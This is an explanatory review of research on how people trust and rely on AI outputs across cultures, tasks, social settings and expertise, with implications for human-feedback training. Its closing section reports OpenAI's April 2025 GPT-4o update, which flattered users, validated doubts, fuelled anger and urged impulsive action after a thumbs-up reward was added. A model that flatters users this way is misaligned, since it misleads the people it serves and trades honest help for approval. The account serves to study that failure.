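Another study using a trust game found that people in Japan and the United States differed in how they treated an AI, but found no difference in whether they trusted it. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people recruited in Japan in 2021 with 604 Americans from an earlier study, using two games. In the trust game, the first player can take a safe 30 points or let a partner decide. The partner then either gives both players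 70 points or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing. Letting the partner decide earns the first player more points on average only if the partner's chance of sharing is above 30/70, or about 43 percent.

With an AI as the partner, 79 percent of Japanese first players and 78 percent of American ones took the risk. But when the AI went first and took the risk, 56 percent of Japanese players shared the points, compared with 34 percent of Americans. Americans who exploited the AI also felt less guilty than Japanese players who did (0.7 compared with 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6). With human partners, the two countries did not differ significantly. People in Japan may apply norms of fairness to machines more than Americans do, but these results are only weak evidence about whether they believe an AI's answers.

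A more recent experiment, reported in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to everyday use. Japanese and American employees wrote three awkward emails to a boss, such as a refusal to do a task. They wrote the first unaided and could ask for an AI draft for each of the others. One draft was direct, and the other was indirect and apologetic, a style more common in Japanese workplaces.

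The analysis covered the 86 Japanese and 89 American participants who asked for both drafts, and most of them kept nearly all of the text. In the Japanese participants' emails, 90.4 percent of the words came from the draft when it was indirect and 86.9 percent when it was direct. For the Americans, the figures were 93.7 and 94.5 percent, not a statistically significant difference. A familiar style made little difference to how much text people kept, even among the Japanese participants.

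Sakai and colleagues also found that people's emails moved further from their usual style when the draft's style was foreign to them, and they conclude that culturally mismatched drafts are more disruptive. But people's readiness to keep what the AI wrote is enough to explain the finding. Anyone who keeps nine-tenths of a draft will end up with an email close to it, so a draft further from their usual style will shift their email more.

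The countries differed more in whether people asked for a draft at all. In Japan, 97 percent of participants asked for both drafts, compared with 64 percent in the United States. Some Americans who asked for neither said they preferred to use their own words or doubted that AI could handle delicate matters. The Melbourne survey would suggest the opposite pattern, since Japan's average trust score was lower than that of the United States. The gap also makes the comparison of how much text people kept less reliable, because the analysis left out the Americans who were most reluctant to use AI.

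### Separating language, nationality and culture

The evidence is strongest for an effect of language on reliance, because Rathi and colleagues compared the same people's reliance across languages. The effect they measured combines the language itself with the norms that people associate with it. Bilingual people may carry habits from one language into the other, so the gap could be larger between people who speak only Japanese and people who speak only English.

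Comparisons between countries usually can't separate language from nationality. Sakai and colleagues' Japanese participants wrote in Japanese and their American participants wrote in English, so either could explain the differences. One exception is in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first study, where Nigerians and Americans both chatted in English. Nigeria was among the countries where participants found the chatbot more humanlike, and the United States was among those where they found it less so. Language alone can't explain that difference, but income or culture could.

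A chatbot may also behave differently in each language. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) gave three models personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage, and varied both the language and the user's stated country. When the prompt was in the user's native language, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave more weight to family and community, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more weight to the individual. GPT-5.4 responded only to the stated country. A difference between German and Japanese users could therefore come from the chatbot. Sakai and colleagues avoided this problem by showing everyone translations of the same drafts.

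Culture is harder to isolate because few of these experiments measure it. Karpus and colleagues say they use "culture" to mean only country of residence. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used an index of each country's cultural distance from the United States. People in culturally more distant countries tended to find the chatbot more humanlike, but the correlation of 0.52 was not statistically significant with only ten countries.

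In a study of 500 people in each of 20 countries, Dong and Conway directly measured which psychological traits people think a job such as doctor, judge or journalist requires, and whether they think AI could have those traits. Together, these beliefs predicted how attitudes to AI in six occupations differed between countries. This is better evidence that culture matters than a difference between nationalities alone, because it identifies which beliefs might be responsible. But the study didn't test whether people rely on particular answers from AI, only their attitudes to it.

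Some apparent national differences in attitudes to AI may reflect attitudes to information in general. Hazra and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Understanding Trust in AI as an Information Source*, measured trust in AI answers to policy questions among more than 2,900 people in 11 countries. Trust was lower in high-income countries, as in the surveys. The pattern of trust in AI closely matched that of trust in traditional information sources, but not trust in other people. This fits the survey finding that trust in AI correlates with confidence in institutions.

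People's attitudes towards AI may still be a poor guide to how they use its answers. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human advisers more than AI ones, yet tended to shift their moral judgments towards the AI's advice.

Researchers could separate the effects of language, nationality and culture by repeating the bilingual test with Japanese-English speakers in both Japan and the United States, and asking them how much hedging they expect from other people in each language. If participants who expect more hedging also rely more on hedged answers, that would be direct evidence that a norm affects reliance.

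## Experiments on task, setting and social pressure

A person's trust in a chatbot can change from one question to the next, even within the same language and country, depending on what they want from it, who will find out that they used it, and what the people around them think of that. Many experiments on these influences measure trust in people who use AI, not trust in AI outputs. The two are connected, because someone who expects others to think less of them for using AI may rely on it less, even if they trust its outputs.

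### Tasks and subjects

In *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025) asked 280 Italians to rate six imaginary AI systems on a seven-point scale. Two of the systems worked in healthcare, two in insurance and two in personal relationships. Within each pair, one system made recommendations and the other generated something, such as a diet plan. Before rating them, each participant read a history of AI, an account of its technical abilities or, in the control group, a recipe for tiramisu.

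The subject affected trust far more than the type of system or the introductory texts did. Participants trusted AI most in insurance and next most in healthcare, both above the midpoint of the scale, and rated it below the midpoint for personal relationships. The F statistic, which compares the differences between conditions with the unexplained variation, was 208 for the subject and 24 for the type of system. Very roughly, this means the subject accounted for a bit under a quarter of the variation within a person's ratings and the type of system for about 2 percent. The introductory texts made no significant difference to trust.

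In a study by Guidi and colleagues, participants trusted recommendation systems more than generative AI in insurance and relationships, and trusted the two about equally in healthcare. The researchers had predicted that the hype around systems like ChatGPT would make people trust generative AI more. But the study used only one example of each type of system for each subject, so people may have been reacting to those particular examples.

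People may also think that computers handle numbers better than feelings, which is a belief about ability, not a norm. A norm could produce the same ratings if people expect advice about a relationship to come from someone who cares about them. There is some evidence for a norm. According to the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, Claessens, Veitch and Everett found that people judged others more harshly for using AI on social tasks than on practical ones such as writing code or organising schedules. Observers thought that people who used AI for a social task cared less about it.

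People also trust the same chatbot more for some tasks than for others. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two thirds of them in computer science. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.05 for summarising, 3.01 for coding, 2.52 for problem-solving, 2.22 for entertainment and 2.19 for finding references. The gap between summarising and finding references was large, at about 0.8 standard deviations.

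One explanation is that people are more willing to use AI when they can easily check the result. A student who trusted ChatGPT with debugging told the researchers that "either it gets it right or I still have the bug". Another looked up references from ChatGPT and found that they did not exist, so low trust in references may reflect experience. Neither explanation fits entertainment, where it is unclear what it would mean to trust a joke.

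Students who trusted ChatGPT's references more also tended to trust ChatGPT more in general, with a correlation of 0.31. Bouyzourn and Birch see this as a sign of automation bias, a tendency to accept machine output too readily. But the students gave references the lowest average trust rating of all eleven tasks, so as a group they seem to have known that ChatGPT's references can be unreliable.

### The social cost of using AI

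People expect others to think less of them for using AI at work, and they are often right. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people that tested both claims. Dolan (2025) describes the designs in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In the first experiment, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either generative AI or an ordinary dashboard. The AI group expected managers and colleagues to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and were less willing to mention the tool.

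In the second experiment, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, help from another source, or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the others. The employee's age, gender and occupation made no difference.

Disclosing AI use also lowers trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran with more than 5,000 people. Students trusted a professor 16 percent less after learning that he or she had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 percent less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less when the designers disclosed it. Trust still fell when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output.

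Trust fell further when someone else revealed the AI use than when the user disclosed it, but people who use AI still have a reason to keep quiet if they are unlikely to be exposed. If disclosure lowers a client's trust in a designer by 20 percent and exposure lowers it by 30 percent, the designer loses less trust on average by keeping quiet as long as the chance of exposure is below two thirds (20/30). Surveys that ask people whether they use AI may therefore undercount those who do.

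Schilke and Reimann think that disclosure breaks an expectation that people do their own work. They tested this in a later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), with written interviews and an experiment using short fictional cases. Disclosure made a person's way of working seem less typical, the person less committed and the work less authentic, and participants who had these impressions reported less trust. The experiment varied the disclosure but not the impressions, so it is good evidence that disclosure lowers trust but weaker evidence about why.

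*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment on news, comes closer to measuring trust in an output. It compared articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. It found that only the detailed disclosure lowered readers' trust, although both kinds led more readers to check the sources. About two thirds of participants still preferred detailed disclosures. Training a model on such preferences would lead to more disclosure and less trust. That result might be good if the extra checking catches errors.

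### Relying less when someone is watching

Fear of being judged can make people rely less on AI even when following it would improve their work. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, showed this with 450 American freelancers hired through the job marketplace Upwork, all experienced in data annotation or related work. Each worker sorted 50 blurred pictures into categories such as "bear" and "clock". After each choice, an AI recommended a category, and the worker could switch if the two differed. Almog told everyone that the AI was right 85 percent of the time.

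A human resources specialist then scored the workers, and these scores affected who was offered a second job at double the pay. In the control group, the specialist saw only how many answers were correct. In the other groups, the specialist also saw how often each worker had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told the workers what the specialist would see, and that the specialist would judge how accurate they were likely to be on the same task with the same AI.

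Workers switched to the AI's answer 30.5 percent of the time when their switches were private and 26.2 percent when they were visible, and accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 percent. Over 50 pictures, that is about two fewer switches and one or two more mistakes. Observed workers spent two seconds longer on their first choices, but those choices were no more accurate.

Almog's model explains why accuracy falls. Suppose the AI is right with probability κ and a worker thinks her own answer is right with probability p. If nobody sees her switches, she does best to switch whenever p is below κ. If she expects a penalty for switching that is worth λ in accuracy, she switches only when

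p < κ − λ

If κ is 85 percent and the penalty is worth 10 percentage points, a worker who is 80 percent sure of her answer will keep it, even though the AI is more likely to be right.

Almog assigned the workers to groups at random and gave them all the same information about the AI's accuracy, so there is little reason to think that those under observation trusted the AI less. They relied on it less because of how relying on it would make them look. A researcher who judged only by their behaviour would underestimate their trust in the AI.

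Almog also asked workers which of three compliments they wanted in their public feedback: effort, skill or confidence in their own judgment. The share choosing confidence more than doubled when the feedback would also show whether they had used the AI more than average. Almog concludes that workers fear heavy use will make them look unsure of themselves. However, the instructions had reminded these workers that heavy reliance on AI might concern future employers, which may have made them worry more.

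Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their strong record on the platform did not restore their use of the AI. Their fears were realistic. Almog later had some of the workers score one another's results and tied their pay to their eventual partner's accuracy. On average, the scorers penalised three additional switches to the AI slightly more than one wrong answer.

### Colleagues who use AI

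Other people's use of AI could affect a person's reliance in two ways. If experienced nurses follow an AI's advice, a new nurse has some evidence that the advice is good. She also learns that following it won't embarrass her. The experiments by Almog and by Reif and colleagues show how peers judge AI use and when those peers stop objecting to it. They do not measure either effect directly, because the researchers did not tell participants how often their peers followed AI advice.

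In Reif and colleagues' third experiment, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well their chosen candidate had performed a task. Dolan reports that managers who did not use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't either, while managers who used it often were more likely to prefer daily users. The fourth experiment, with 1,006 people, varied the task. When the task was sending personalised emails, a digital task that suited AI, the penalty disappeared and participants rated AI users as slightly better suited to it.

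Other researchers found a more persistent penalty. Schilke and Reimann (2025) report that it was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed 1,026 engineers the same Python code and varied only whether the author was said to have used AI. Engineers who thought the author had used AI rated that person's competence 9 percent lower on average, although AI is well suited to coding. The penalty was larger for women and older workers, whereas Reif and colleagues found no difference by gender or age. Professional standards may explain part of the contrast, since the engineers were judging someone in their own field.

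AI use can be common at work without being socially acceptable. The software company Atlassian reports in *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* that 94 percent of American knowledge workers use AI at work. In its experiment with nearly 1,000 of these workers, participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague for a prominent project if the colleague had disclosed using AI, even though the work was identical. In Bicchieri's terms, people may know that their colleagues use AI (an empirical expectation) and still believe that their colleagues disapprove of it (a normative expectation).

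The penalty may fade as more people use AI. *Inspired or entitled?*, a paper on how people react to colleagues' AI-assisted work, argues that using AI reveals less about a person once everyone does it. Reif and colleagues' results also suggest this, but their study did not randomly assign managers to use AI. Managers who already approve of AI are probably more likely to use it, so approval could explain both their use and their choice of candidate.

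Non-experimental evidence suggests that people rarely mention their peers as a reason for trusting AI. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) analysed 197,618 Reddit posts about generative AI. Personal experience was the most common reason for trust or distrust. The reasons also included the experiences of friends, family and colleagues. But people may tend to describe what happened to them when they post, and they may not notice how much their colleagues influence them.

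Almog's design could test whether workers treat their colleagues' behaviour as evidence about the AI or respond to what others might think. Researchers could tell some workers that most of their colleagues follow the AI's advice and others that most reject it, then make answer changes visible for half of each group. Workers would be treating colleagues' behaviour as evidence if it affected them equally in private and in public, and responding to what others might think if it affected them only in public.

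### AI drafts and the style of emails

People's norms influence how they use AI, and AI could in turn change the norms. In their experiment on AI-drafted emails to a boss, Sakai and colleagues also counted expressions that make a message more indirect or less of an imposition, such as apologies and polite forms of request. Without AI, Japanese participants used more of them than Americans did. Compared with those unaided emails, the number per 100 words changed as follows:

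| | Direct draft | Indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese participants | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American participants | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Drafts in everyday use would probably cause smaller shifts, because Sakai and colleagues chose the scenario and pair of drafts with the greatest contrast in style for each type of email. Prompts in Japanese also produced more indirect drafts than prompts in English, with 10.5 of these expressions per 100 words compared with 7.8. A Japanese employee who writes prompts in Japanese may therefore get a draft closer to the local style than the direct one in the experiment.

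These results show that the emails changed, but not whether the norm did, because Sakai and colleagues did not measure what participants expected from other people's emails before or after the experiment. They argue that people who receive such emails may gradually adjust their expectations. For example, an American manager who receives many AI-written apologies might start to find a plain request rude. Testing this would require following both writers and recipients for months.

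If expectations did change in this way, raters who had become used to AI-written messages might prefer that style, and training on their ratings would pass it on to the next model.

### The rater's situation and the user's

Paid raters are in a different situation from the model's users. A rater comparing two answers about blood thinners will not take the pills, and one comparing two apologies will not send either. A user may worry about what a boss or a sister will think, while a rater has more reason to worry about the client who checks the ratings.

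Almog's experiment suggests that this second worry matters, because its participants were experienced online workers doing an annotation task, and they gave less accurate answers when they thought the evaluator would disapprove of how they reached them. Raters may similarly choose the answer they think a client wants. The effect could be larger for judgments of tact or tone, which have no correct label to check answers against, but the experiment doesn't test this because all its pictures had one.

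Some effects of the situation disappear from the training data altogether. Suppose people's reluctance to take relationship advice from AI lowers the reward of every such answer by the same amount, c. In the Bradley-Terry formula, c cancels out:

(r(A) − c) − (r(B) − c) = r(A) − r(B)

Paired comparisons can therefore show which advice raters prefer, but not whether they would want relationship advice from an AI at all. A dataset of such comparisons could miss the largest effect Guidi and colleagues found, the difference between topics, even if every rater felt it strongly.

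The situation can also change which answer is better. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to draft an apology to her sister. Raters prefer a polished version to a plain one by a reward difference of 1, so about 73 percent choose it. People who have to send the apology might prefer the plain version by the same margin, because a polished one could look AI-written and suggest they didn't care enough to write it themselves. Only 27 percent of them would choose the polished version, but training on the raters' choices would make the chatbot more likely to produce it.

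Researchers could measure this gap by asking the same people to compare the same drafts twice, once as paid raters and once when they have to send the draft they choose to someone they know.

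## Comparisons of experts and casual users

Raters and users may also differ in what they know about the subject. A cardiologist can tell whether an answer about heart drugs is right, while most patients have to guess from the way it reads. Asking experts for ratings would remedy bad ratings only if experts judge AI answers well and broadly agree on what a good answer is. The evidence on both points is mixed.

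### How experts took advice before chatbots

Psychologists study advice-taking by asking people for an estimate, showing them some advice and then asking again. The weight on advice measures how far people move towards it:

weight on advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a person in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and changes the guess to 153, the weight given to the advice is 0.5.

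*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) compared how 70 American national security professionals and 301 online workers used advice. Everyone guessed a person's weight and forecast three events, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. They all received the same advice, but the researchers told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a person. The online workers relied on the advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm. The professionals relied on it little in either case, and their forecasts were less accurate than the online workers' when both groups thought the advice came from an algorithm.

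Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring advice made the experts less accurate. But the test included only three forecasts, and the advice was not always good. Its Brier scores, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible, were 0.08 for Tesla's sales, 0.42 for Brexit and 1.55 for whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack. The average was 0.68, worse than the 0.5 a person would have scored by answering "50 percent" to all three.

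It is also unclear whether the professionals gave advice little weight because of their expertise. Two of the four tasks had nothing to do with national security, and the groups differed in other ways (67 of the 70 professionals were men). The professionals may have been used to trusting their own judgment.

### Casual users and wrong answers

A chatbot can argue for its advice, which a bare number cannot do. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. In one experiment, the assistant argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations or for the wrong answer in all four. In the fifth, it argued against an answer that the participant had got right and felt very sure of. Some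 participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. The table shows how often people gave up their right answer in the fifth conversation:

| | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people did not learn to distrust an assistant that was always wrong (the difference between 38 and 48 percent was not statistically significant). With feedback, they learned to distrust the bad assistant but also to trust the good one, and two thirds of them then made a mistake by following it. Casual users often get no such feedback. For example, someone who asks a chatbot whether a mole looks dangerous may not find out for months whether the answer was right.

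Trust in the AI was also high before participants had seen whether its advice was reliable. In a later experiment with GPT-5, Jones and colleagues compared AI advisers with human ones. On the first question where adviser and participant disagreed, the AI persuaded participants 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for human advisers. Nearly everyone who talked to the AI could tell it was an AI. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', which may have made it seem better informed, but the researchers did not vary length separately.

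Medical answers are a more worrying case. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had GPT-3, a much older model, answer patients' questions from the website HealthTap, where doctors had already replied to them. Four physicians sorted the AI answers into high and low accuracy. Then 96 members of the public rated a selection of the AI answers and doctors' replies without knowing who had written them. On a five-point scale, average trust was 4.26 for the accurate AI answers, 4.06 for the less accurate ones and 3.85 for the doctors' replies. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. People also found both kinds of AI answer easier to understand than the doctors' replies.

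Shekar and colleagues see this as a danger to the public, but the answers labelled "low accuracy" were not always wrong. If three physicians answered "maybe" when asked whether an answer was accurate and the fourth answered "yes", the answer went into the low-accuracy group. These physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. Six other physicians, who did not know the source, rated the AI's answers about as accurate as the doctors' on average. The public's trust may therefore have been less misplaced than the paper's title suggests.

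Three of the four physicians who knew the source also rated the doctors' replies and gave them higher marks than the AI's. A strict rater would mark both down, so strictness alone can't explain the gap. Like the engineers who thought less of a colleague for using AI to write code, the physicians may have been applying a professional norm about who should give medical advice.

### What experts check and what they take on trust

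Experts can compare an answer with what they already know. Casual users have to rely on other signs, such as how easy the answer is to read, how long it is and how sure it sounds. Another sign is consistency. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) cites research in which people noticed whether an AI's responses were consistent more than whether they were correct. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) points out that people looking for health information lack the medical knowledge to check an answer reliably. For them, deciding whether to ask a chatbot at all may be more useful than trying to judge its answer.

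Being able to check an answer is no guarantee of doing so. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly:

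| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The radiologists had first received a run of good advice, as had the participants whom the helpful assistant later misled. The exact figures may not hold in a clinic, because the researchers invented the suggestions and chose how many would be wrong. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than their seniors do. It adds that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check.

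Experts also respond to superficial signs of quality, though perhaps different ones. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared physicians' answers with and without help from a language model. Physicians who were wrong adopted the model's correct answer 64 percent of the time, and those who were right resisted its wrong answer 65 percent of the time. Both rates differed greatly depending on whether the model's answer had a supporting citation. Physicians adopted correct answers 77 percent of the time with a citation and 34 percent without one, and they resisted wrong answers 35 percent of the time with a citation and 92 percent without one.

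Suppose citations caused the whole difference. They would then gain 43 points when the model was right and lose 57 points when it was wrong. If q is the share of these disagreements in which the model is right, citations help on balance only when

43q > 57(1 − q)

which means that q must be above 57 percent. The citations may not deserve all the credit or blame, though, because answers with citations could differ from the others in other ways, such as how plausible they were.

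### Knowing the subject and knowing AI

The radiologists and physicians knew medicine but may have known little about how AI goes wrong, and these two kinds of knowledge can have different effects. Logg and colleagues asked participants how certain they were that they knew what an algorithm is. The professionals and the online workers gave similar answers, so familiarity with algorithms can't explain much of the difference between them. Across both groups, people who claimed more familiarity took less advice, whether it came from an algorithm or a person.

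*Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a survey of the British public, found that use of language models was the strongest predictor of trust in their outputs. Regular users trusted them more on every topic. This doesn't contradict the result for algorithms, since someone can use a chatbot daily without knowing how it works. As in the Melbourne survey, it is unclear whether the use or the trust came first.

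NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70 percent did. For one group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into GPT-4o's suggestions, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The course did not fully protect the physicians from these errors. It may still have helped, but the trial can't show whether it did because it had no group without the training.

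### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Researchers can count an expert's mistakes in reading mammograms because each mammogram has a right answer, but there is no right answer for qualities such as tact and caution. Developers who use expert ratings for these qualities in effect treat the expert's judgment as the correct answer, and average the ratings if experts disagree.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested this practice in mental health. Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies on five-point scales for eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential for harm. The replies came from four chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, and responded to invented messages from people with symptoms such as suicidal thoughts, delusions or inattention. Before rating them, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing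 the scales and practising together.

The raters still disagreed widely. By one common measure, only about 27 percent of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the replies, and the rest came from disagreement and error. They disagreed most over replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicide, where ratings were on average about 0.60 points from the reply's mean, and least over replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), where the average distance was 0.46 points. Disagreement was therefore greatest on the topics where mistakes are most dangerous, but the gap between the highest and lowest topics was only about 0.14 points.

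The worst agreement was on boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply stated the limits of what an AI can do. Here Jafari and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203. This statistic compares how much raters disagree about the same reply with how much they would disagree if someone shuffled all the ratings at random:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A negative value can mean that the psychiatrists preferred opposite replies, but it can also mean that some rated more strictly than others. Suppose one rater gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2. Neither prefers any reply to any other, but their ratings differ every time, whereas two ratings drawn at random from the pool would differ half the time. Alpha is then 1 − (1 / 0.5), or −1.

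The experts similarly disagreed about boundaries. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while Expert A's average was 3.8. In an interview, Expert C said a reply earned a high mark only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Both are defensible norms for a chatbot. More careful definitions would let raters agree on whether a reply contains a reminder, but wouldn't resolve their disagreement over whether it should contain one.

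RLHF usually trains on comparisons between replies. If the psychiatrists had compared replies instead of scoring them, Expert C's strictness would have cancelled out, just as a general reluctance to take relationship advice from AI does. Expert C gave both replies a 2 for boundaries in about 85 percent of all possible pairs, and comparing two such replies can't show that Expert C wanted a reminder in both.

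The interviews suggest that the psychiatrists also differed in what they valued. Expert A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone. Expert B worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and not try again. Expert C gave more weight to the user's culture. A reply that offered a suicidal user only a crisis number might satisfy Expert A and disappoint Expert B. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each view is in the profession.

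### Specialists judging their own field

Experts may disagree because they apply different standards, but asking them to write those standards down does not necessarily help a model predict their judgments. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) adjusted a small language model to predict the scores nine experts had given business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. They first used only each expert's professional background, then added the expert's own account of how he or she assigned scores. Adding the account improved the predictions for one expert, made no difference for another and made them worse for the other seven.

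Experts may judge partly by habits they can't put into words. Lin and colleagues also note that they collected the accounts after the scoring, so some experts may have been justifying their scores in hindsight. The method is another possible cause, because its designers built it to change facts stored in a model, not the model's standards of judgment.

Knowing a subject better may not produce more agreement either. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), a handful of experts, mostly computer scientists, compared long AI-written reports on research questions. When two experts judged the same pair of reports, they agreed 55 percent of the time, if we count it as a disagreement when one declared a tie and the other picked a winner. Giving those cases half credit raises agreement to 83 percent, so many of the disagreements were between a slight preference and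 none.

Hwang and colleagues then compared experts judging questions in or near their field with experts judging questions they had written themselves on topics they knew intimately. An AI judge's overall scores matched the experts' preferences in 65 percent of pairs (39 of 60) in the first case and 57 percent (43 of 75) in the second. Hwang and colleagues conclude that AI judges resemble a general researcher more than a true specialist. The samples are too small to establish this, and the questions also differed between the two cases.

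When the experts saw the AI judge's reasons for disagreeing with them about whether a passage was relevant, they insisted on their own answer about equally often on topics in their specialty and topics near it. But they switched to the AI's answer more often on the nearby topics, while on their own topics they tended to call the difference a matter of opinion. A developer who shows raters an AI's verdict before they finish could therefore end up with ratings that repeat it, especially from people working slightly outside their specialty.

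### Who should judge empathy

For some qualities, it isn't obvious that the expert's opinion should count most. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three communication experts and a larger number of crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks) rated 200 text conversations on 21 qualities. In each conversation, a person offered support in response to a problem. People wrote all of the supportive replies but not all of the problem descriptions.

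The experts agreed with one another fairly well, with a typical score of 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed most on things they could point to in the text, such as whether the supporter gave practical advice, and less on whether the supporter showed understanding. Experts and crowd workers agreed less with each other, with a score of about 0.33. Crowd workers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 qualities. When one supporter wrote that "we all wish things were different", the experts saw it as dismissive because it turned a personal trouble into something everyone has. One crowd worker agreed, but others thought it validated the feelings described or showed understanding.

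This evidence favors hiring experts, but in some of the conversations, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies they received. On six of the nine qualities these people rated, crowd workers agreed with them more closely than experts did, with typical agreement of 0.33 compared with 0.11. If the goal is to make people feel understood, there is a strong case for treating their own ratings as the correct ones.

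Kumar and colleagues' less flattering explanation is that both the crowd workers and the people seeking support gave generous ratings out of politeness, which would make their scores similar even if they valued different things. People can also feel better after a reply that does them no good, and perhaps only an expert would notice.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to choose between users' ratings and experts' doubts when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By April 27, OpenAI had changed the model's system prompt, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

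OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong with a model update. The company trains its models with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked like an improvement when tested on its own.

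Before release, the new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company's expert testers had doubts. They were experienced model designers who knew how OpenAI wanted its models to behave, but they were not necessarily experts in medicine or any other subject. None of them specifically flagged sycophancy, but some were concerned about the change in tone, and some said the model felt "slightly" off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could have settled the matter, and it released the new version based on the users' response despite the testers' doubts.

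The trial was not an independent check on the new reward. OpenAI says it judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and how much people use the model. A model that had learned to earn thumbs-up would probably do well on the ratings even if its answers were no better.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 5 on the main reward and 1 on thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 4 and 3. If w is the weight on thumbs, the totals are

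honest: 5 + w

flattering: 4 + 3w

Training favours the honest answer as long as w is below 0.5. Above that, it favours flattery, even though the main reward is unchanged and still higher for the honest answer.

How much the buttons contributed is uncertain. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift, but it calls the whole explanation an early assessment. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account reports a test in which OpenAI trained the model without the thumbs data and left everything else the same, which would separate the effect of the buttons from that of the other changes.

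OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That might help if people tire of flattery, but it would not protect someone who stays satisfied with bad advice.

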